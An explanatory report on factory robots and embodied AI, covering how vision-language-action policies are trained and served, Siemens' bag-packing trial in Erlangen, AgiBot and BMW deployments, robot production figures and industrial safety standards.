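# Robots and embodied AI in manufacturing, and the pace of deployment

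## Factory robots today and what embodied AI adds

Embodied AI is software that uses sensors and motors to control a physical machine, such as an arm on a production line, a humanoid robot in a warehouse or a driverless car. Factories have used robots since the 1960s, and most of them repeat movements that a person programmed in advance. Companies and laboratories are now trying to replace that programming with learned behaviour, so that robots can handle objects and situations that no engineer described beforehand. How fast such machines spread depends partly on what they can do, and also on practical matters such as what they cost, how often they stop and how quickly factories can build them.

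### How a conventional industrial robot works

The International Federation of Robotics, the trade body that counts industrial robots, follows the International Organization for Standardization in defining one as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes" (IFR, 2026). This means a mechanism that motors can move in at least three independent ways and that its owner can reprogram for another job. The familiar form is an arm with rotating joints. Some robots instead slide along straight rails, and others hang a light tool from several thin linkages for very fast picking.

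The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, lists four main components in a robot system. The manipulator is the arm, and the end-effector is the tool at its tip, such as a gripper or welding torch. The controller holds the program and drives the motors. The teach pendant is a portable device that a programmer uses to set up the job.

OSHA (1987) called the usual method of programming "teach-and-repeat", and the agency's current manual still describes most robots as working this way. The programmer uses the pendant to steer the arm to each position the job needs, in steps such as up-down, left-right or clockwise, and stores that position. The programmer also adds instructions to close the gripper or start the weld. The arm moves slowly during teaching because the programmer may be standing within its reach; the American standard of the 1980s recommended no more than 250 millimetres a second. In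 production, the controller plays back the stored positions and instructions at working speed. Sensors called encoders measure the position of each joint, and the controller corrects the motors until the joints match the stored values.

This makes the arm very repeatable, but the loop measures only the arm, not where the part is. The rest of the installation has to guarantee the part's position, using clamps, trays with a moulded pocket for each part, or feeders that shake screws until they all lie the same way. According to OSHA's manual, the robot's movements are predictable if the workpiece and the surroundings stay constant, but a change in either can alter them.

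Factories usually put barriers or other safeguards between ordinary robots and workers, because an arm that plays back a path will follow it whether or not somebody is standing there. The arm can also sweep with great force through a space much larger than its base. Collaborative robots are the exception, since their designers intend them to work alongside people. OSHA warns that a small robot is not necessarily safe, and that even an arm with a three-kilogram payload can do a very dangerous job.

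Teach-and-repeat fails when parts arrive in an uncertain state. In a bin of loose metal brackets, for example, each bracket has a different pose, described by six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. A stored path fits only one pose. To handle this variation, factories have for years used vision systems that compare a camera image with a model of the part, calculate the six numbers and adjust the path.

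That remedy doesn't work for soft parts. A short list of numbers can't describe the shape of a cable, a rubber seal or a piece of cloth, and the shape changes as soon as the gripper touches it, so a measurement taken before the grasp is wrong after it. Tangled parts are even harder, because pulling one wire harness out of a box also moves any others hooked into it. There are too many cases for engineers to write a rule for each, and people still do much of this work.

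### What embodied AI changes

Embodied AI replaces the stored list of positions with a policy, a learned program that turns what a robot senses into movements. Researchers write it as a function, *a* = π(*o*), where *o* is the current observation (camera images, joint positions, sometimes touch or force), π is the policy and *a* is the next movement or short run of movements. The robot carries out *a*, takes a new observation and runs the function again, typically many times a second. If a cable slips in the gripper, the next image changes, so the next movement can change too.

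A policy can learn to respond suitably to a slip without anyone foreseeing it and writing a rule, but someone has to supply the experience the policy learns from. It may fail when it meets something unlike that experience. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which take an instruction in words along with the images.

A robot's body doesn't determine whether it uses a learned policy. An ordinary factory arm can run one, and a humanoid can play back a fixed dance routine without any learning. Here, "humanoid" means a robot with two arms and a roughly human upper body, on legs or wheels. The argument for this shape is that workplaces, tools and shelves already suit human bodies. Legs matter less on a flat factory floor, and some companies sell wheeled robots as humanoids.

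Conventional robot makers are also interested. The International Federation of Robotics puts greater autonomy through AI first on its list of trends, according to The Robot Report's *IFR names top 5 global robotics trends of 2026* (2026).

A robot on a production line must do its task well and fast enough to keep up with the line. Engineers measure speed using cycle time, which is how long a station takes to complete its task once, and takt time, which is the pace the line must keep. Takt time equals the available time divided by the units required. If a plant needs 450 units from a shift with 27,000 seconds (seven and a half hours) of working time, the takt time is 27,000 / 450 = 60 seconds. A robot with a cycle time of 75 seconds would complete only 360 units in that shift, however well it did each one, and every station downstream would run short of parts.

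A taught program takes nearly the same time on every cycle. A learned policy may recover from a missed grasp without help by trying again, which a taught program usually cannot do, but the retry may take more time than the line allows.

### Moravec's paradox

AI excels at mathematics and writes much of the world's new software, yet handling a cable is still hard for it. Roboticists call this pattern Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old child. Rodney Brooks, Marvin Minsky and others made the same observation in the 1980s.

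Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has refined seeing, balancing and grasping over many millions of years, so people use these skills without noticing the work involved. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because humans are not especially good at it. On this view, how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how hard it is to build a machine that can do it.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made a related point in 1966: "We can know more than we can tell." A person who opens a plastic bag cannot say how much force each finger applied, so a programmer cannot copy those forces into a robot's instructions.

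The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the paradox describes which problems AI researchers have found worth working on and doesn't predict anything. Face recognition gives his objection some support. It is an ancient and effortless skill, so on Moravec's account it should have resisted automation, yet computers now do it very well. The evolutionary age of a skill is therefore not enough to predict how long a machine will take to acquire it.

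A shortage of training data and practice explains more of the present gap. Mathematics and code exist as text in enormous quantities, and a computer can check a proof or run a program automatically, so an AI system can learn from a great many attempts. There is no comparable record of physical handling. Video shows hands moving but not the forces in the fingertips. Each attempt on a real robot takes time and wears the hardware, and often a person has to put the objects back afterwards. Simulation reduces the time and wear, but thin, flexible materials are among the harder things to simulate accurately.

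Handling a plastic bag involves most of these difficulties. Depth cameras measure the film poorly because it is transparent and shiny. Its two layers cling to each other, and the opening has no fixed place or shape. The grip must be firm enough to hold the film without tearing it. Once the robot's fingers close, they block the camera's view of the spot they are gripping. An AI model that writes excellent code could write a program for the robot, but the program would still need to specify how hard to pinch this particular crumpled bag and when to let go. That information has to come from sensing and practice.

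Robots may eventually learn to handle the bag. But AI progress in mathematics or programming is weak evidence about progress in handling objects, so robots need their own tests.

### How many robots there are

Conventional factory robots are already very common. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026) reported a record 5 million in use at the end of 2025, up 9% in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots in 2025, an increase of 11%. The total in use grew by only about 410,000, which implies that roughly 200,000 older robots dropped out of the count. Many of the robots installed each year therefore replace existing ones.

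China took 59% of the new machines, more than nine times as many as the next country.

| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | fewer than 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |

China's share of the robots already in use is smaller than its share of new ones, because its boom is recent. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) puts China's stock at around 2 million, about 4.5 times Japan's. That figure comes from the federation's previous annual count, when it was a little over two fifths of the world total.

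Chinese buyers are mostly in industries that make rigid parts in long runs, which is work that teach-and-repeat robots do well. According to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), electrical and electronics firms installed 96,400 robots in 2025, the car industry 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700, together 72% of the total.

Robots are still scarce in most factories. The world average is 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every 66, according to IFR figures from November 2026. South Korea leads with 1,066, and Germany has 469.

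The newer kinds of robot are made in much smaller numbers. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated world production in 2025 at about 16,000 humanoids and 81,000 quadrupeds, four-legged machines used mostly for inspection and security. Their estimate for robotic arms was 570,000, close to IFR's count of industrial robots, which measures nearly the same thing. They also estimated production of 33 million wheeled robots, but most of these are vacuum cleaners.

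Shipments of humanoid robots have risen quickly since. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Two Chinese makers, AgiBot and Unitree, accounted for about three quarters of them. *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, gives a later Counterpoint count of more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter and more than 38,000 over the first nine months.

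These figures are less certain than those for industrial robots. For 2025, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* matches Epoch AI's estimate, but Omdia counted somewhat more than 13,000, according to Fortune (2026).

Estimates for the first half of 2026 vary more widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports counts of 22,000 from Counterpoint, 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese vendors. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap. For example, Counterpoint's ranking includes Galbot, whose products include a two-armed machine on wheels that a stricter definition might exclude. All the counts for 2026 point to steep growth, but none is accurate to within ten per cent.

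Only 13% of the humanoids in Counterpoint's half-year count, or about 2,900 machines, went to manufacturing. Factories install around 300,000 industrial robots in six months, about a hundred for every humanoid.

A robot that has been shipped may not be doing a job. Denain and Rivière judge that most of today's humanoids cannot do much useful work, and that most of the demand comes from research and marketing. For widespread use, a robot must be able to do the job within the takt time, on the parts that actually arrive. Companies must then build enough of these robots, install them and keep them running.

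Robot capability and robot production can advance at different rates. A developer can copy an improved policy to every compatible robot almost at once, but each additional robot needs motors, gearboxes, a place on an assembly line and, later, somebody to repair it. Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work, and conclude that production would still take years to catch up. Factories could also produce humanoids by the hundred thousand before the machines do enough useful work to justify their cost.

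## How a learned policy is trained for one factory task

Siemens has tried a learned policy on a bag-handling job at its factory in Erlangen, Germany. A robot must pick a transparent bag holding a manual and a connector cable from a pile of similar bags and put it into a cardboard package. The package already contains the product, so the bag must fit into the remaining space, with nothing sticking up above the product, or the package will not close flat. Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) describe the attempt in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*. They started with π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that the American company Physical Intelligence had already trained on many other tasks, and trained it further for this job.

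### From camera images to movements

A VLA receives images, an instruction in words, such as "put the bag in the box", and usually the current positions of the robot's joints. The Siemens cell had three cameras, one on the wrist of each of its two arms and one on the frame.

Software first converts these inputs into tokens, which are lists of numbers in a common format. A vision encoder divides each image into small patches and produces a token for each patch. According to Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, developers now usually use an encoder trained on pictures paired with text. A picture of a cable and the word "cable" already produce similar numbers after that training.

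The tokens pass through a vision-language model, a large neural network trained on images and text from the web. Its layers mix information between tokens, so the numbers representing the word "bag" depend on the image patches that show a bag. A smaller network, the action expert, uses the result to produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model from Physical Intelligence, with a vision-language network of 4 billion parameters and an action expert of 860 million. Each chunk contains 50 commands, which cover one second of motion on most of the company's robots. The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 commands before it switches to a new chunk based on newer images. A simple motor controller moves the joints towards each commanded position.

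The number of commands a robot executes from each chunk is a compromise. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, point out that a robot reacts slowly if it executes many commands before using new images. If it switches chunks too often, it may jerk, because one chunk may go around an obstacle on the left and the next on the right.

It is unclear how much the web training helps with a factory job. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested models on household tasks after removing parts of their training data. Without web data, the model became worse at following instructions about kinds of object missing from the robot data, but its overall performance showed no statistically significant change. Removing the data from other types of robot reduced performance much more. A robot at a packing station handles the same few objects all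 day, so experience of handling things probably matters more there than a wide vocabulary.

### Learning from demonstrations

Most of the training examples come from teleoperation. At Siemens, a Meta Quest 3 virtual-reality headset tracked the operator's movements, and software passed them on to the two grippers. The computer recorded the images, joint positions and commands from each attempt as one episode. The team worked hard to make the controls respond quickly, because if the arm lags, the operator overcorrects and the policy learns to imitate the overcorrections.

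Imitation learning adjusts the policy's parameters until it gives a high probability to what the operator did. If *A* is a recorded chunk and *o* is the observation, including the instruction, training minimises

loss = −average of log π(*A* | *o*)

over all the recorded examples.

A simple way to do this is to have the policy predict a single chunk and penalise its squared distance from the recorded one. This can fail when there are several good ways to act. Suppose half the demonstrations pass 10 centimetres to the left of an obstacle and half pass 10 centimetres to the right. The prediction with the smallest average squared error goes straight into the obstacle. The same problem arises with a bag in a pile, because an operator may grasp it from more than one side.

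Flow matching deals with this by training a network to turn random numbers into a plausible chunk. For each recorded chunk *A*, the training program draws a chunk of random noise *N* and a number *s* between 0 and 1, and blends the two:

*A*ₛ = *sA* + (1 − *s*)*N*

The network *v* receives the blend, the value of *s* and the observation, and must predict the direction from the noise to the recorded chunk, which is *A* − *N*. In the form used in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026), the loss is

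loss = average of ‖*v*(*A*ₛ, *s*, *o*) − (*A* − *N*)‖²

When the robot is working, there is no recorded chunk, so the policy starts from fresh noise and turns it into a chunk in *n* steps, adding *v*/*n* each time. For example, if a chunk has only one number, the noise is −2 and the right movement is 8, then the direction *v* is 10. A perfect network using five steps adds 2 each time, giving 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. With the obstacle, some random starting points lead to the left-hand route and others to the right-hand one. The loss still contains a squared error, but the network also receives the partly finished chunk, so once that chunk leans toward the left-hand route, later steps can keep it on that route.

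π0.5 uses ten of these steps and π0.7 uses five. Black, Brown and colleagues did not use flow matching from the beginning, because training goes faster when the model treats movements as tokens, like words. Producing such tokens one after another is too slow for controlling a robot, however, so they added the action expert in a second stage. They combined the two methods in one formula, token loss + α × flow-matching loss, with α = 0 for the first 280,000 training steps and α = 10 for the last 80,000.

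A low loss on recorded data does not guarantee that the robot will succeed. A small error moves the arm to a position slightly outside the demonstrations, where the next prediction is likely to be worse, and the errors build up. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of a robot arm that moves chess pieces, found that the only way to judge a fine-tuning choice was to run the policy in many complete trials.

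### Computing while the robot moves

At 50 commands a second, the robot needs a new command every 20 milliseconds. Black, Galliker and Levine measured 76 milliseconds for π0.5 to produce a chunk, plus 10 to 20 milliseconds for the network connection. If the robot executes 25 commands and then waits for the next chunk, it moves for half a second and stands still for about 90 milliseconds, or roughly 15% of the time. The pauses also change how the arm moves, and because the demonstrations contain no such pauses, the policy has to act in conditions it did not see in training.

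Their remedy, real-time chunking, starts computing the next chunk while the robot is still executing the current one. The robot carries out about six more actions before the new chunk is ready. The algorithm therefore fixes the first six actions of the new chunk to match the old one and generates the rest to follow smoothly. The old chunk's influence fades over these later actions, so the new images can change the movement. The method resembles software that fills in a missing part of a photograph to match its surroundings.

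The computation takes slightly longer this way, 97 milliseconds instead of 76, but the robot no longer waits for it. After the cameras take their pictures, the arm still follows the old plan for about six commands, or 120 milliseconds, before it can respond to those pictures. If a bag slips just after one set of pictures, the slip will only show in the next set.

The three researchers tested the method in 480 trials on six tasks, including plugging in a network cable and lighting a candle with a match. With it, the robot performed the same motion 20% faster than with pauses. Adding 200 milliseconds of delay did not reduce its throughput, whereas the robot that paused became steadily slower. Averaging the overlapping chunks, a simpler remedy, made the arms shake enough at the longer delays to trigger their protective stop. The Siemens team also used real-time chunking and found it critical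 for smooth and accurate movement.

Other researchers are trying to shorten the computation. *AdaVLA* (2026) found that ten steps of the action expert took nearly twice as long as one pass through the vision-language network. *MambaAct* (2026) replaced π0.5's action expert with one a tenth the size, which cut the time for these steps by 58.8% on real robots without lowering the success rate.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and practice

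Developers pretrain a model on varied data, often thousands of hours of it, before anyone chooses the factory task. Most of that data need not resemble the final job. For example, Physical Intelligence wanted π0.5 to do housework, but 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework.

Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller set of examples from the specific robot and task. Physical Intelligence publishes code and model weights for this, and Siemens used them. Full fine-tuning changes all of the model's parameters. Another method, LoRA, leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of additional ones, so it can run on a single graphics card.

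A customer's data can improve a policy more if the developer uses it in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. When Physical Intelligence did this with data from Weave, a company whose robots fold laundry, repeated missed grasps fell by 42% and interventions by 50% compared with fine-tuning alone. A factory that downloads a finished model and fine-tunes it does not get this benefit.

A skilled operator seldom drops the bag, so good demonstrations seldom show how to pick it up again. Recovery data covers these cases with episodes that begin from a failed grasp or a bad placement. Reinforcement learning also uses the robot's own attempts, including the ones that fail.

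Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe one such method, RECAP. The robot attempts the task, a person records whether it succeeded, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A second network, the value function *V*, learns to estimate from the images how far the attempt is from success. The researchers then calculate the advantage of each action, which measures how much better things went than expected:

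advantage = reward over the next few steps + *V*(afterwards) − *V*(before)

In this example, each step has a reward of −1, and *V* is minus the estimated number of steps remaining. Before a grasp, the estimate is 300 steps remaining. If the grasp goes well and the estimate ten steps later is 270, the advantage is −10 − 270 + 300 = 20. If the bag slips and the estimate rises to 350, the advantage is −10 − 350 + 300 = −60. The policy trains on all the actions, good and bad, each with a label that marks whether its advantage was high. When the robot is deployed, the software sets the label to "high".

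On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One of the tasks was assembling cardboard boxes that a factory used for real packaging. Flattened boxes bend and stick together, so this task is closer to the Siemens job than most laboratory tests are.

π0.7 puts a similar idea into the general model. Ai and colleagues labelled training episodes with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, and could therefore include failed attempts without teaching the model to fail. At work, the robot receives the label for a fast, top-quality attempt with no mistakes. With no further training for each task, π0.7 matched the specialist RECAP models at making espresso, and it achieved more successes per hour at assembling boxes and folding mixed laundry.

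Several groups have published success rates in 2026, and the rates depend heavily on the training method. *VLA-Precision* (2026) tested nine chemistry tasks on a real robot. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, π0.5 succeeded 67.8% of the time and its predecessor, π0, 59.4%. A policy that also practised on the robot, for an average of 46 minutes per task, reached 98.3%. The gap was wider on the hardest task, where the practised policy succeeded 90% of the time and π0.5 only 10%.

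*FluxVLA Engine* (2026) reports an improvement of similar size in towel folding, from 62.1% with plain imitation to 99.4% with a version that gives some examples more weight. It also compares models on real robots. On one set of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 65 of 90 trials and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 in 56. But GR00T N1.7 came first on another set with 88%, so a manufacturer would be unwise to choose a model from a single ranking.

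Small differences between such results mean little, because trials on real robots are slow and researchers run few of them. The chess study had 25 trials per model on its real arm. A policy that succeeds in 20 of 25 trials could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 61% to 91%. Simulated tests are cheaper but can mislead. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reviews evidence that some models with nearly perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. Such changes happen often in factories. *PACER* (2026), a study of robots that take products apart, lists variation between products, scarce demonstrations and the cost of testing among the things that make industrial work different.

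### The packaging job in Erlangen

In the Siemens study, the team first built a copy of the cell in a company laboratory, with two UR7e arms, standard two-finger grippers and 3D-printed fingertips for handling plastic. They recorded around 900 episodes there, mainly to find a way of doing the job that operators could repeat consistently.

A person would shake the bag so the contents fall to the bottom, then curl it to fit the space, but the team gave up both movements. Shaking is fast and hard to teleoperate consistently. It is also repetitive, which is a problem because π0.5 has no memory of what it has just done. Curling the bag needed more dexterity than the operators could manage through the robot.

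In the simpler method they settled on, one arm grips the bag by an empty part, lifts it so that gravity pulls the contents down, and inserts it into the package. The other arm pushes in anything that sticks out and presses the bag flat.

The team then had about two weeks on the factory floor. They began with an easy version of the task and removed the restrictions in stages.

| Stage | Conditions | Episodes |
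|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Fewer bags, contents settled at one side, every bag safe to grasp where it lay | 693 |
| Round 2 | As in round 1, but the robot had to move some bags before grasping them | 199 |
| Round 3 | Dense piles and scrambled contents, as in production | 1,401 |
| Between rounds | Recovery from failed grasps, multiple picks and bad placements | 242 |

These add up to 2,535 episodes and about 10 hours of recordings, an average of about 14 seconds per episode. The recordings were only part of the work, which also included the laboratory phase, building the cell and reviewing every episode by hand. The review removed less than 5% of the data. After each round, the team trained the policy on everything collected so far. They used LoRA on the cell's computer for the first two rounds and full fine-tuning on a company cluster for the last. The policy had to succeed in at least 70%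 of test attempts before they moved to the next round.

In the final test, the robot had to empty a bin of 30 randomly placed bags in each of three trials, with one minute for each attempt. In Trial 1 the contents of the bags had settled to one side, while Trials 2 and 3 had no restrictions. Zhu and colleagues write that the final success rates "did not meet expectations", but they do not report the rates. They do report the share of failed attempts in Trials 2 and 3 that involved each type of error, and these percentages limit the possible success rate.

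| Error | Share of failed attempts | Count if 26 attempts failed |
|---|---|---|
| Contents left on top of the product | 65% | 17 |
| Several bags grasped at once | 23% | 6 |
| Bag not fully inserted | 15% | 4 |
| Poor or failed grasp | 15% | 4 |

The counts add up to more than 26 because some attempts contained more than one error. In Trial 3, two types of error each occurred in 7.7% of the failures. One in 13 is 7.7%, and no smaller number of failures can produce that figure. In Trial 2, three types each occurred in 23% of the failures, which is 3 in 13, and 13 is again the smallest number that fits. Each trial therefore had at least 13 failures in 30 attempts, so at most 17 attempts, or about 57%, succeeded.

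The true success rate may be much lower. If 26 attempts failed in each trial, the percentages would be the same, but only 4 attempts in 30, or 13%, would have succeeded. Even the favourable reading is below the 70% the team required in the easier rounds, and a packing station that fails on two bags in five needs a person beside it.

The most common failure happened late in the task, after the robot had put the bag in the package. Small accessories sometimes lay hidden under the manual, or the hook on the cable's plug caught on the manual. The team traced many failures to cameras with a poor view. The wrist camera, for instance, was at an extreme angle to the package, and much of its view was blocked. More demonstrations would not help much if the images don't show where the cable is, but the team thinks a view from the second arm's camera might help.

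The failures in the recovery data also may not have resembled the ones the policy produced by itself, because operators steered the robot into each failure before recording the recovery. The team now recommends letting the policy run and having a person take over when it goes wrong, as in RECAP.

The study also shows limits to a pretrained model's generality in a working cell. The team installed light panels to keep the lighting constant and fixtures to hold the bin and the cardboard package in place. A conventional robot needs fixtures for the same reason. No clamp or moulded tray could have fixed the position of the bag, and the learned policy removed the need to do so, but the engineers still controlled nearly everything else. They also changed the job to suit the robot. The finished policy was specialised for one bag and one package, and a new product with a different accessory might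 well require more demonstrations.

Newer models could reduce that effort. π0.5 dates from April 2025, and the newer π0.7 can use up to six earlier images from each camera, taken a second apart, which gives it some memory. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model folded T-shirts with a pair of UR5e arms and Robotiq grippers, which are close to the Siemens hardware, although its training data contained no laundry folding by those arms. Its success rate matched that of experienced operators trying the task on those arms for the first time.

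That is impressive transfer from one robot to another, but the model's training data included plenty of examples of other robots folding shirts. Air fryers hardly appeared in that data, and when the model was tested on one, it completed only part of the task until a person explained the steps. Packing a transparent bag under a strict height limit may be more like using the air fryer than folding T-shirts.

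### Running the models for many robots

The Siemens cell had its own industrial computer with a powerful graphics card (GPU), which is reasonable for two arms bolted to a frame but a poor solution for a hundred mobile robots. In *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*, Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues (2026) compared a small GPU that could be mounted on a robot with a server reached over Wi-Fi. The small GPU took up to three times as long to produce a chunk, even when the server's time included network delay. They also cite earlier work in which running the model on board shortened a robot's battery life by up to 45%.

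Robots can share a server because each one needs it only briefly. A robot using π0 requests a new chunk about every 500 milliseconds, and the computation takes 100 milliseconds at most, so a GPU that serves one robot is idle at least 80% of the time. Several models for different tasks can also fit on the same GPU, since a typical VLA needs around 10 gigabytes of memory and a server GPU has 80 or more.

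A GPU that serves many robots has to answer each one in time. The two parts of a VLA have different bottlenecks. The vision-language network is limited mainly by how fast the GPU can calculate, and the action expert by how fast the GPU can move data in and out of memory. Adamopoulos and colleagues built a system, Robion, that uses this difference by running the vision-language network for one group of robots while it runs the action expert for another. It also gives priority to the requests closest to their deadline. For a single model, this allowed a GPU to serve 1.5 times as many robots as running the two parts as one unit.

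In the largest test, four GPUs served 64 robots using eight different models, and at least 98% of the requests met their deadline. That is 16 robots per GPU, so computing hardware need not be a large obstacle to using VLAs in a factory. But at a 2% miss rate, a robot that sends two requests a second would receive a late answer about every 25 seconds. It could often continue with the unused part of its current chunk, but if that ran out, it would have to stop and wait.

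The server can also be outside the factory. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began a trial service that lets customers upload their data, fine-tune its latest models and run them from the cloud. Real-time chunking makes running a model remotely more practical because it can tolerate an extra 200 milliseconds of delay. It cannot make up for a lost connection, because a chunk lasts only about a second. A factory that relies on a distant server, or on a single one in the building, therefore has to plan for all its robots stopping at once.

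## Fitting a robot into a running production line

Installing a robot takes more than a trained policy and a computer to run it on. Parts have to arrive where the robot can reach them, the machines on either side have to exchange signals with it, and it needs a way to stop without hurting anybody. Engineers usually have to arrange all this while the plant keeps making its normal product. AgiBot has published unusually detailed dates for one such installation, at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer Technology's tablet factory in Nanchang, China.

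### From the choice of task to handover

A plant's process engineers usually choose the task together with the robot's maker or an integrator, a firm that builds robots into production lines. They look for a repetitive job in which a mistake does little damage. Longcheer, for example, chose the stations that test finished tablets. AgiBot's G2, a two-armed robot on wheels, takes a tablet from the conveyor, places it in a test fixture and sorts it as good or defective after the test.

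The site survey comes next and generally takes days. Engineers check the robot's reach, the floor, lighting and wireless coverage, and time the existing work to find the pace the robot must keep. A short visit can miss reflections and dust, since both may vary with the season or the shift. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) mentions them as causes of perception problems in factories.

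Mechanical engineers then design the fixtures and trays that present the parts to the robot, which can take weeks if a workshop has to make them. AGIBOT (2026) announced that the Longcheer system needs "no custom tooling". That is plausible for this job because the conveyor already delivered the tablets and the tester already had a fixture to hold them. Other lines can need more tooling. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Intelligence for Flexible Manufacturing*, point out that a line building several car models is less precise than a dedicated one, but car assembly often still needs an accuracy of 0.05 millimetres. Either the robot's sensing or an extra fixture has to compensate for the lower precision.

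Controls engineers and IT staff connect the robot to the line. Most factory machines are controlled by a programmable logic controller, a rugged computer that switches outputs on and off according to its inputs. At a typical test station, the tester signals that it is empty. The robot inserts a product, withdraws its hand and signals that it is clear. The test starts only after that signal. A factory database records the result against the serial number. If a message is lost, the robot may wait indefinitely or put a second product on top of the first.

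Zhang (2026) reports in *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* that a joint team at Longcheer found and fixed about 60 problems, including sensor misreadings that led to collisions and mismatched communication protocols that lost commands.

The robots began on a secondary line in December 2025 and moved to the main line in March 2026. AgiBot says the project took four months and integration on the production line took 36 hours. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) attributes the 36-hour figure to simulation, which the company says replaced months of debugging on site. But the robots had about three months of practice in the same factory before they joined the main line, so another buyer should expect the process to take months.

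Debugging continued after that. From 23 to 28 June, AgiBot livestreamed eight robots at work, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). That account describes round-the-clock operation, but Zhang gives the hours as 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. Early in the trial, one robot lost communication with its tester and two tablets ended up stacked, so a person had to step in. The robot switched to another station and resumed work after about two minutes.

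Before handover, the buyer and the integrator run an acceptance test against agreed figures for cycle time, yield and downtime, often once in the integrator's workshop and again on the line. A short test is weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that completes *N* cycles without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/*N*, at 95% confidence. To show a rate below one in 1,000, it must complete about 3,000 cycles without a failure, which takes about 17 hours at 20 seconds each. AgiBot's eight-hour demonstration in April completed 2,283 tasks without an error, slightly too few to show that rate.

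Acceptance targets for a proof of concept can be much looser. The British company Humanoid tested a wheeled robot that moves plastic crates, first in-house and then for two weeks at the Siemens factory in Erlangen. Siemens' *The Rise of Embodied AI* (2026) reports that the robot met every target, including 60 crates an hour, more than 30 minutes of continuous autonomous work and a success rate above 90%. At that speed, a 90% success rate allows six failures an hour.

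After handover, the plant's technicians typically clean cameras and replace worn grippers, while the robot maker's engineers maintain the policy. AgiBot says retraining for a product change takes at most four hours. A new kind of task takes more work, and Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robotics business, told Yicai that specialist engineers still have to train the robots for each one. AgiBot has started training outside developers to maintain and debug its systems.

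### BMW's staged tests at Leipzig

BMW takes a slower route, which it describes as a paper assessment, a laboratory test at the robot maker's site using real BMW tasks, a first test in a plant, and then a pilot. The robot at Leipzig is AEON, a wheeled humanoid that Hexagon Robotics of Zürich unveiled in June 2025. It had its first test in the plant that December, and BMW scheduled another from April 2026. The pilot, in battery assembly and component production, had begun by June, according to dpa-AFX's *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026). AEON therefore took about half a year to get from its first plant test to a pilot, and Stuff (2026) reports that the pilot involves just two robots.

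| Step | Who does most of the work | Dated example |
|---|---|---|
| Paper assessment | Buyer's specialists | Leipzig, before December 2025 |
| Laboratory test | Robot maker, on the buyer's tasks | Leipzig, before December 2025 |
| First trials in the plant | Robot maker and plant engineers | Longcheer, December 2025 to March 2026; Leipzig, December 2025 and from April 2026 |
| Joining the main line | Joint team | Longcheer, 36 hours |
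| Pilot in production | Plant staff, with the maker's support | Leipzig, from June 2026; Spartanburg, ten months in 2025 |

BMW's earlier pilot of Figure AI's robots at Spartanburg, in the United States, went from laboratory to production faster than BMW expected. BMW had picked a favourable place, a body shop that was already highly automated, where transport robots brought nearly all the material and the staff had experience with new machines. Even so, BMW found it essential to involve the people responsible for production IT, occupational safety, process management and logistics early on.

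BMW Group (2026) plans a less orderly job next at Spartanburg, in which the newer Figure 03 would take unsorted parts from containers and arrange them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them.

### Safety rules for industrial robots

*How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) opens with an accident at a Ford plant in Michigan on 25 January 1979. Robert Williams had gone to fetch parts by hand from a storage rack when a robot that did the same job struck and killed him. Keeping people away from moving robots has been the basic safety rule ever since.

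The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Part 1 is for the robot's maker and Part 2 is for the integrator. The revision incorporated TS 15066, an earlier document on robots working beside people. It also applies the word "collaborative" to an application rather than to a robot, because the danger an arm poses depends partly on what it carries, such as a blade.

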